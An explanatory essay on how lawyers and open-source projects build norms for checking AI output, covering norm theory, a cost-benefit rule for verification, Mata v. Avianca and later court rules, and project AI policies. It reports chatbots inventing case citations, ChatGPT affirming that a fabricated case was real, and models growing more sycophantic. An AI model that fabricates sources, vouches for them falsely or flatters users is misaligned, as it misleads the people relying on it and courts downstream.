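# How practitioner communities form and spread norms about verifying AI output

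## What a verification norm is and why AI output needs one

A verification norm is a shared expectation in a community about who checks AI output, how thoroughly, and before which step in the work. Lawyers, programmers, researchers and consultants have been working out such norms since large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, became able to draft passable briefs, code and reports. Some are written into court rules or the policies of software projects. Others are unwritten and enforced only by colleagues' disapproval, for example when a brief cites a case that nobody has opened.

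Suppose a lawyer has a model draft a brief that cites a dozen earlier decisions. Looking up each decision in a legal database takes a few minutes, but reading each one to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for takes much longer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists invented cases, invented quotations from real cases, and real cases whose holdings the brief misstates among the errors courts see. A look-up exposes invented cases, but the lawyer has to read a real case to find out whether the brief misstates it. If the lawyer does neither, opposing counsel may do the checking at their client's expense, or court staff at the public's. If nobody checks, a party can lose to a precedent that never existed, and the error can spread. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, attached an invented decision to the sanctions order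 as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then briefly included the decision's full text, with working links to other invented cases.

A programmer might have a coding tool write a change to an open-source project and submit it as a pull request, which someone reviews before the change enters the shared code. The programmer could read the change line by line, and automated tests will exercise parts of it, but the person most likely to read it closely is a maintainer, who decides what enters the project and never asked for this change. It may have taken ten minutes to write and may take an hour to review. If the maintainer approves it without careful review, any bug in it will reach users who have never heard of the programmer or the maintainer.

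### Expectations and behaviour

People may check AI output even when somebody else might do it, and *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains such behaviour by what people believe about one another. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough people in the relevant group follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who do not. A lawyer who would check every citation even if the whole profession had stopped is therefore following a personal standard rather than a social norm.

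The condition also separates norms from conventions. A convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, needs little enforcement because everyone wants to do what others do. Checking AI output is a chore, and each person does best privately by skipping it while the others keep up the group's reputation. Bicchieri models this kind of conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by shirking whatever the other does, so both shirk and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When a norm is backed by sanctions, a player no longer gains by shirking while others cooperate. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Two law firms with the same policy could therefore settle into opposite habits, depending on what their lawyers expect of each other.

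On Bicchieri's account, people infer those expectations from what others visibly do, or from its consequences. Checking leaves little for them to observe, because an error-free brief looks the same whether or not its author read every case.

Social psychologists make nearly the same distinction. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, call what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve of the injunctive norm. In one of their experiments, 139 visitors returning to a hospital car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish. Visitors dropped the handbill 11% of the time on the clean floor and 41% of the time on the littered one, although disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases. When a stranger drew attention to the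 floor by dropping a handbill first, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. Littering is very different from signing a brief, but the experiment shows that people can break a norm nearly everyone endorses when they see evidence that others ignore it.

This complicates the hope that public embarrassment will teach a profession to check AI output. The programmer Simon Willison had that hope in 2023, when the first well-known case of fabricated citations (references to sources that do not exist) made the news. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called the assumption naive, because a public database by then held 116 such cases from twelve countries, 20 of them from that month. A lawyer who reads about these cases learns that judges disapprove, but also that plenty of colleagues do not check. Nobody can tell how many from such a list because, as UNC Law Library points out,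 it includes only people who were caught and whose court reported it.

Bicchieri distinguishes legal rules, which come from the state and spell out whom they bind, when, and with what penalty, from social norms, which are vaguer, have no clear starting date, and work through praise, gossip and lost reputation. A rule can exist without a norm to support it, as when a court requires a certificate that everyone signs without thinking, and a team can hold a strict expectation that nobody has written down. A software project's AI contribution policy, its written rules on how contributors may use AI, falls somewhere between because it is written like a law but isn't backed by the state.

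### How a norm spreads

The usual vocabulary for how norms change comes from the study of international politics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" such as the campaigners for women's suffrage try to persuade a critical mass of states. After a tipping point comes the cascade, in which other states imitate the adopters because they want legitimacy or esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. About forty-eight adopted it in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic movement demanding it. Many norms stall before the tipping point, and none is guaranteed to complete the cycle.

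Finnemore and Sikkink built this scheme for states. Its stage names are useful for lawyers and programmers, but its tipping threshold is not. They observe that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm. That figure is meaningful when there are about sixty states and each one legislates or signs in public, but a profession has many thousands of members, and an individual lawyer's decision to start checking leaves no record. A court can also order the lawyers before it to comply, whereas the international system mostly lacks direct power to punish.

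Their test for whether a norm exists transfers better. They separate the norm from the behaviour and look for justifications. The United States felt obliged to explain why it still used land mines in Korea, which showed that it recognised a norm against them. By the same test, a lawyer's apology to a judge for not having read the cited cases is evidence that the norm exists, even though the lawyer broke it.

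### Two older duties

Both professions had an existing practice to build on, which for lawyers was signing court filings. *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985), a law review article, traces the idea behind it to Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century Supreme Court justice, who held that counsel who signed a pleading vouched for its substance as well as its form. The historical sources he cited did not go that far. The drafters of *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which first appeared in the 1930s, took it largely from earlier equity rules, including one on counsel's signature. Read literally, the early version required signers to do little more than read the document and honestly believe in it. A 1983 amendment required a reasonable inquiry and replaced the honest-belief test with an objective one.

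In *Business Guides* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a party who signs a filing bears a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for its truth and reasonableness. The Court had already read Rule 11 as placing sanctions on the individual lawyer who signs, not on the law firm. According to the summary in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signature now certifies, among other things, that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing has no improper purpose. These duties apply regardless of who or what wrote the draft, so a lawyer who signs a model's work is as responsible for it as one who signs a junior colleague's work.

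Programmers already had a verification norm, code review, before AI tools arrived. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes it as an informal, lightweight process in which developers inspect a peer's change before it enters the shared code. Review catches bugs, and it also affects how developers behave. In interviews for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), all but one of the engineers reported that their teams practised it, and engineers who expected a review worked to meet their peers' expectations. Those expectations are normative in Bicchieri's sense.

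Reviewing AI output differs from reviewing a colleague's work. Over months, a reviewer can learn where a colleague is strong and where they are careless, but a model's competence is uneven and varies from one run to the next. A coding tool with too much freedom may also install software or run commands while making a change, which a colleague's patch doesn't do by itself. The engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability as shared by the team when a peer reviewed their code, but as theirs alone when the feedback came from a language model. Practitioners surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review* (2025) expected humans to stay accountable for AI-generated code, and some foresaw having to "review the AI review".

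Signing work makes the person who submits it responsible for it, while code review relies heavily on the person who receives it. Reviewers don't gain more time when drafting becomes easier.

### When a check pays

Whether a particular check is worth making comes down to four quantities. Let p be the chance that the work contains an error, q the chance that the check finds it, L the loss if the error slips through, and c the cost of checking. Without the check the expected loss is p × L. With it, the checker pays c and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L. The check pays when the saving exceeds the cost:

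**p × q × L > c**

(Strictly, L should be net of the cost of repairing an error once someone finds it.)

Versions of this rule appear in quite different models. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers of a scientific paper can ignore it, trust it or verify it. Verifying beats trusting when the chance that the paper is wrong, times the damage from relying on it, exceeds the cost of verification, which is the rule above with a perfect check. That cost is the price of scarce attention, so it can rise when more papers compete for the same readers. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar comparison for whether to upgrade from a weaker check to a stronger one, in chains where each AI agent builds on the previous agent's output. It also cautions that p in such a chain depends on how well the earlier steps were checking,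 so p can't be treated as fixed when the checks change throughout the chain.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which checking a draft takes five minutes on average, repairing a defect takes ten, and a missed defect takes somebody 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. But models don't come with a known defect rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85% takes 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect, so people have to check many drafts before they can justify stopping.

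Misjudging p, the rate at which drafts are defective, wastes time in a way that is easy to miss. On Lijo's figures, if more than about 8.5% of drafts are defective, a worker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value will look 12 minutes faster per task, but the task will take 33.5 minutes longer once someone has dealt with the extra defects. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer checking briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This result comes from one model following stated costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. People can also check too little because of habituation, which dulls attention with repetition, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

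The rule's result also depends on whose loss is counted in L. Suppose an AI-written change has a 5% chance of containing a serious bug, and a thirty-minute read would find half of such bugs. A missed bug wastes two hours of the contributor's time and a hundred hours across the whole community, including users. The read saves the contributor an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 120, or 3 minutes, but saves the community 150. A contributor who understands the odds and isn't lazy could therefore still skip it. The read breaks even for the contributor only if a missed bug loses them twenty hours, so blame, a ban or some other penalty would have to add the equivalent of eighteen hours to their expected loss from a missed bug.

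*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap formally. Workers weigh their own gains, losses and effort, while the institution has separate stakes in the result. Workers who are poor at catching errors may then delegate too much to the AI and check too little, even without any psychological bias. A small difference in skill can be enough to switch a worker from checking the AI's output to passing it on unread. The model is theoretical, but it gives a reason to want norms even when nobody is careless, because norms make the person who decides whether to check bear part of the shared loss.

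### AI errors in late 2026

The p in the rule has fallen, at least for the best models. In November 2026, Губайловский reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider (*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*) on a Stanford study that found the newest models almost never invent references. Nearly half of the weaknesses the study tracked had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

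Models still make other errors. The most accurate model answered 68% of questions correctly on a test of factual recall listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in autumn 2026. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found several chatbots repeating false claims from the internet, even after it had published articles about those claims. How often a model errs also depends heavily on the task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial paperwork through four models. All four extracted fixed fields from fund documents without a mistake. On reconciling account balances, they averaged 80%, with scores ranging from 99% for one commercial model to 32% for one with openly available weights.

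Ahuja's results on citations bear more directly on the lawyer's problem. When the models worked from real public filings, 7 to 8% of the passages they cited were not in the filing. On the summarising task, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the whole set of tasks, though, confidence and sources did help reviewers. Without either, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of the output. Asking the tool for both cut that share to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

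Perhaps the biggest change is in how errors look. Clumsy prose and missing references used to be signs that the author had not taken much care. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that as polished text, figures and citations become easier to produce, readers can infer less about reliability from presentation. In terms of the rule, a quick skim now has a lower q, and a check that finds as much as before takes more work.

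Better models will not necessarily close the gap between the cost of producing work and the cost of verifying it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that production costs will fall faster, because verification depends on scarce experts and on waiting to see how things turn out. That seems least true where software can do the checking, as with formal proofs. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues more convincingly that however reliable the best systems become, anyone can still submit work from a worse one. A maintainer or court clerk who receives a clean-looking document usually cannot tell which system produced it or whether its author read it first.

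## How courts turned a general duty into specific rules

### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and needed earlier decisions to support this. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what they did next from sworn testimony and a chat log.

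Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service had only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and thought it was a kind of super search engine. He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and it invented them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but hadn't read any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty-five years.

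Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases and two weeks later told the court that they could not find most of them, listing seven by name. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz assumed that the cases were unpublished or hard to access. Castel also searched, found nothing, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, though it was Schwartz who was away. LoDuca then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In one of them, *Varghese*, a claim over a death turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and the text ended without a conclusion. Schwartz had already searched for the full decision without finding it, but he did not tell the court.

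On 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned, Schwartz admitted that he had used ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and it answered that it was. At first he presented them as proof that the tool had misled him, but he later said that he already suspected the answer when he asked. He had also described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, but under questioning he conceded that it had been his research.

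Castel could deal with this under the existing Rule 11. The reasonable inquiry it requires includes checking whether existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. An invented decision is not existing law, and LoDuca had made no inquiry. Since a 1993 amendment, the duty has also covered lawyers who keep relying on a filing after learning that it has no merit, as the two lawyers did for weeks after Avianca's reply. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

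*Mata* is a narrower ruling than its fame suggests, because in the federal circuit that includes New York, a judge who raises sanctions without a motion from the other side must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. Castel found bad faith in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry, and in evasions and false statements by both LoDuca and Schwartz. He remarked that if Schwartz's research had only been sloppy, it would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith, and that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth early. The ruling therefore left some doubt about how courts should treat a lawyer who checks poorly but admits the mistake at once.

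### Standing orders and the bar's advice

Some judges acted before Castel ruled. *The New York Times* reported the affair on 27 May 2023, and three days later Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued a standing order, a set of requirements for everyone appearing in his court. Lawyers had to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his explanation that the tools make up quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath to uphold the law.

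*Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, a form on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, puts both alternatives in one sentence, so a lawyer can sign it without revealing which one applies. It is also worded in the future tense, as a promise to check. The judge learns that the lawyer knows the rule, but not that anyone has checked a particular brief.

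Other judges wanted to know more. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in a journal for judges, collects three orders from the following ten days. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, not only generative AI, and to certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois asked lawyers to name the tool and explain how they had used it. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade asked lawyers to mark the passages a program had drafted and to certify that using it had not exposed confidential business information. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), Judge Michael Newman in Ohio banned all AI except legal search engines.

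Lawyers interviewed for *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) welcomed the Texas order as a reminder of their existing obligations. By February 2024, about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had issued some kind of AI order, according to a Law360 figure cited in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026). Alexander Paykin, a New York lawyer who opposes disclosure rules, writes that most of these judges have since narrowed or dropped their orders or let them lapse, but he gives no count.

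The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered requiring a certificate much like Starr's with every brief. It invited comments, which were mostly hostile, and in June 2024 it decided against a special rule. Instead, the judges reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence.

A month later, the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, issued *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) on how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. Such opinions don't bind anyone directly, but state regulators and courts often draw on them. The opinion covers six areas, including competence, confidentiality and fees, and 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* notes that its drafters expected to have to update it. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an "appropriate degree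 of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence, according to the passage quoted in Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* (2026), a software vendor's guide.

The word "appropriate" leaves room for lawyers to check less when they know a tool well. The National Law Review published the objection that vendors keep updating their models, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability, and a lawyer who checks case research less carefully may file fake citations. The objection is a good one for citations, because by Lijo's figures a lawyer would need hundreds of clean drafts to establish a low error rate, and an update can make that record obsolete. But some adjustment of checking to experience seems unavoidable for a first summary of a thousand contracts, where reading everything would defeat the purpose.

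### The court rules of 2026

Local orders in Florida had multiplied until lawyers faced different requirements in different judicial circuits. On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders with one sentence in the statewide rule on signatures, in *In re Amendments* (2026), case No. SC2026-0673. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a hearing, judges may respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule took effect on 15 June, before public comment closed in August. In a companion order, the chief justice called the local orders reasonable but barred Florida courts from requiring disclosure of AI use or separate certificates of accuracy.

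Under an older clause in the same rule, the signer certifies only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief" that a document has good grounds. The new clause has no such qualification, so read literally, it makes a signer responsible for a false representation even if they sincerely believed an invented case was real, although the judge can still decide not to punish it. But a real case with the right name and page number might count as "accurately cited" under the new clause even if it doesn't support the argument.

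New York's court administrators adopted a statewide rule, Part 161, that took effect two weeks before Florida's. As Paykin describes it, the rule is similar to Florida's in that lawyers may use AI without disclosing it but must review each paper carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material. But New York lets individual judges add their own requirements, which Florida forbids. In July 2026, New York's legislature also had a bill pending, A.8546, that would require a separate affidavit with every AI-assisted filing.

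| Rule | Must lawyers disclose AI use? | What must they verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, May 2023 | No | That a human checks any AI-drafted text |
| Baylson, June 2023 | Yes, for any AI | Every citation to the law or the record |
| Fuentes, June 2023 | Yes, with the tool and how they used it | What Rule 11 already requires |
| Vaden, June 2023 | Yes, with the passages drafted | That no confidential information leaked |
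| New York, Part 161, June 2026 | No, but individual judges may add rules | That nothing in the filing is fabricated |
| Florida, rule 2.515, June 2026 | No, and local courts may not require it | That authorities exist and are accurately cited |

### Disclosure or verification

The best argument for disclosure is that readers can no longer spot careless work by its appearance, and disclosure restores some of that lost information. A law clerk who knows that a chatbot drafted a brief can check its citations first. A disclosure form may also alert lawyers who don't know that chatbots fabricate citations. Schwartz said in 2023 that he hadn't known, and a California lawyer gave the same excuse two years later. Vaden's order was also meant to protect confidential information, which citation checks cannot do, because a lawyer may have given a company's secrets to an outside program even if the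 resulting brief is accurate.

It is hard to decide what lawyers should disclose. Paykin argues that the New York bill's definition is broad enough to cover grammar checkers, translation software and the text recognition used on scanned exhibits. If nearly every brief carries a disclosure, the clerk learns nothing from it. Canada's Federal Court asks for a declaration only when AI created content, and exempts tools that merely suggest changes. That is more informative, but lawyers still have to judge borderline cases, such as when they keep five words of a machine-written paragraph. Disclosure can also reveal legal strategy, and it depends on the candour of people who may have reasons to keep quiet. Under the New York bill, a lawyer who files a knowingly false affidavit risks a perjury charge, but the bill states no penalty for leaving the affidavit out. In EDRM's *Are We Choking the Golden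 Goose?*, the retired judge Ralph Artigliere worried that broad rules would stigmatise useful tools.

A duty to verify applies however a draft was produced, so it doesn't need rewriting when drafting tools change. Its weakness is that it depends on people following it, and LoDuca was already under the duty when he failed to check his filing. Restating the duty reminds people of it, and Florida's restatement also specifies the sanctions, but a judge still can't tell whether anyone checked a filing until an error turns up.

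Verification still looks like a better general rule than disclosure. An accurate brief misleads nobody, even if AI drafted it, and a false citation does the same damage when the filer discloses using AI. Disclosure makes most sense where a judge has a separate reason to want it, as Vaden did.

The English courts reached much the same view without individual judges first issuing differing orders. In *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court heard two cases of fabricated citations together. According to Paykin, the judges held that lawyers' existing duties to the court and the powers of the barristers' and solicitors' regulators were sufficient, and they declined to make disclosure compulsory. One judgment could address both branches of the profession, which no single US trial judge can do.

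### Checking the other side's citations

In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers caught the invented cases but never sought reimbursement of their client's legal costs. Courts have since begun to expect lawyers to check the cases their opponents cite, and to notice when nobody does.

The turning point was the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute. Of the 23 quotations from cases in the appellant's opening brief, 21 were fabricated, most attributed to real decisions. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that her lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, none of which stopped the errors. The court said that no filing should contain a citation, whatever its source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally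 read and verified". That is stricter than Florida's wording, which does not expressly require anyone to read the cases.

The court in *Noland* then denied the winning side's request for legal fees. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) called this possibly the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) concluded that lawyers should check opponents' citations to protect themselves financially. Both readings rely on one of the court's two reasons, that the winners' lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications. The other reason was that they had filed no statement of their fees, a routine defect that would defeat a fee claim on its own.

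Two months later, a Minnesota judge was blunter in *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (2025). Judge Laurie Miller of the Hennepin County District Court found non-existent cases in a brief when she looked up the main authorities herself after the hearing. She asked the opposing lawyer why he had missed them, and he said he hadn't thought he needed to check because he believed he had the winning argument. Miller wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations. She did not sanction the opposing lawyer, since he had cited nothing false himself.

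In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago added that a similar failure gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree" than the false citations did. Tamara Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, discusses this alongside several cases in which checking benefited those who did it. An Oregon court made one side's lawyers pay just over $8,000 towards their opponents' fees for dealing with a defective brief. In New York, by contrast, a judge refused fees to a lawyer who supported sanctions only after others had exposed the invented cases, and who had no record of hours spent on them. Large firms make the same mistakes. In April 2026 Boies Schiller Flexner alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell told the court that the people preparing the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies.

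Whether all this amounts to a duty is disputed. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal for *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. Rule 11 covers what lawyers themselves present to the court. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* points out that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know of, but have no general obligation to look for it. April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these rulings, argues, however, that representing a client properly already requires reading the cases the other side relies on.

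Dawson is right about the cases that matter to the outcome. But if the expectation extended to every citation, clients on both sides would pay for checks that usually find nothing, and a fee award repays them only when a check turns up a fake. So far the courts have mostly gone no further than criticizing lawyers and denying them fees, which gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations without making them guarantee their opponents' work.

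### When the judge adopts the error

In a California dispute over custody of a dog, both sides missed fake citations. One owner's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other owner's lawyer replied without noticing, and later drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases as real, which the trial judge adopted. The ABA Journal reports that in March 2026 an appeals court agreed that relying on the cases was an error but refused to correct it, because the complaining side's own lawyer had put them into the draft. The ordinary duty to verify already covered her because, unlike the Minnesota lawyer, she had submitted the false citations herself.

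Rule 11 and its state equivalents bind people who present papers to a court, not the judge who signs the resulting order. A judge's mistake is usually corrected on appeal, but the appeal in this case failed. Rules on judges' use of AI therefore have to come from court administrators. New York's court system issued an interim policy for judges and court staff in October 2025, and Florida's 2026 order preserved its courts' power to regulate how their employees use AI.

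### How the rules travelled

Most of the early decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, but they spread because judges found them useful to quote. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's. The *Noland* judges quoted *Mata* on why a fake opinion is not existing law, and supported their ruling with more than a dozen later orders from around the country. They would not normally have published an opinion in such a routine appeal, but they published this one as a warning. In November 2025, another panel of the California Court of Appeal used a phrase from *Noland*, "relying on fabricated legal authority", to frame the accusation against a lawyer in *Schlichter v. Kennedy*. Westlaw has also added a heading for the use of AI to the index that lawyers have used for more than a century to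 find American cases.

Courts have used bar guidance as evidence of what a lawyer ought to know. The lawyer in *Noland* said he had not known that AI could invent authorities. The judges answered that the State Bar of California had warned about false output in November 2023, nearly two years earlier, and that even a superficial look at the press would have told him. Non-binding warnings can therefore raise the standard of reasonable inquiry for everyone, because each new one makes ignorance harder to excuse. Training has also spread the American Bar Association's opinion, which the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces included in the handouts for a 2026 conference.

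Judges have also designed penalties to teach. Castel made the lawyers in *Mata* pay $5,000 and send his ruling to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He did not order training because their firm had already arranged it. In Maine in May 2026, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create clear procedures at her firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reported. Miller, in Minnesota, doubted that a large fine would deter anyone further. She ordered the lawyer to pay $1,000 and give five presentations to lawyers or law students on the dangers of AI, one of which he could replace with an article. He had told her he was willing, but he was acting under a court order, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs are volunteers.

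In January 2026, Mark Kearney, a federal judge in Philadelphia, sanctioned two lawyers over at least eight invented citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). He ordered one to pay a legal aid provider. The other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others in intellectual property law. Colleagues who had never read the judge's order would then have working rules they could copy.

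## How open-source projects write and copy rules on AI contributions

Each open-source project's maintainers decide how contributors may use AI, since no higher authority settles what contributors owe one another. They usually write their rules in a public file next to the code, where other projects can copy them.

Most open-source projects have not yet written rules on AI contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found such rules in 245 of them. They added the rules of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, and classified all 281 policies by hand. As a test, two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the judgements.

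### What the policies require

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. Contributors must stay closely involved under 67.3% of the policies, for example by reviewing the code, testing it and being able to explain it. Only nine policies allow less involvement. Gemini Voyager, for example, does not require contributors to understand every line an agent wrote. Disclosure is required by 48.8% of the policies, and 43.4% make the contributor accountable for the result. None exempts contributors from accountability, and where a policy does not mention it, the older expectation that people answer for their own patches presumably still applies.

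Projects are stricter about messages than about code. Among the 281 policies, 78 ban AI-written comments, discussion or reviews, and only 39 permit them. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes a similar split at NumPy and SciPy, two Python libraries for scientific computing, which accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Tests can show that code is wrong, but a report of an imaginary bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. A maintainer who asks why a change works also learns little about the contributor if a model writes the answer. These bans are hardest on people who don't write English well, and some projects, such as Directus, let contributors use AI to refine or translate their messages.

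How common bans seem depends on the sample. Robles and German combined an earlier sample of popular repositories with a public, volunteer-maintained list of 106 policies. In the popular sample, 69% of policies allowed AI, while 36% of those on the volunteers' list prohibited it altogether. The volunteers built their list around the debate over AI contributions, so it is more useful for finding arguments for a ban than for estimating how many projects have one.

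The May and September results are also hard to compare. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found in May that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI contributions, compared with 83.3% in September. But the September study covered twice as many repositories, added the 36 well-known names, and also searched the instruction files that maintainers write for coding agents. Maintainers who write such files probably favor AI more than most. The September study also narrowed the negative category to policies that forbid AI. In May that category had included policies that only discouraged it, such as one from the social network Mastodon, whose maintainers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" such contributions. A mildly discouraging policy could therefore have moved into the permissive group without anyone editing it. A gap of five percentage points could also easily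 arise by chance in samples of this size.

### What happens to careless contributors

Many policies include a warning about "AI slop", low-quality material produced in bulk. Hora and colleagues counted 188 explicit countermeasures of ten kinds.

| Countermeasure | Count | Share of the 188 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
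| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | Oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed refuses all contributions from them |
| Restrict new or external users | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy closes mostly AI-written changes from newcomers |
| Require approval beforehand | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus wants significant changes agreed first |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp tells unsupervised agents to stop |
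| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest marks suspected cases "maybe automated" |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code allows three open at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase takes them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty keeps a public list |

The percentages are shares of countermeasures, so the first row doesn't mean that half of all projects close such pull requests. Most of these measures rely on a maintainer's impression that a submission is careless, because the maintainer cannot see whether the contributor checked it. Enforcement therefore takes little effort, but it can also penalize a newcomer who checked the submission and explained it badly. Hora and colleagues did not test whether any of the measures reduces slop.

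### Three views of the problem

Projects under the same pressure can write very different rules because their maintainers disagree about what the problem is. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, read the rules of 67 prominent projects and many of the discussions behind them. In 14 projects, maintainers saw AI code as a risk that ordinary review could not handle and tried to keep it out. The largest group, 40 projects, accepted it under special conditions such as disclosure. The other 13 relied on their existing quality standards and took little interest in the tools. This last group includes Oh My Zsh, which maintains command-line add-ons, and curl, where contributors have the same obligations with or without AI.

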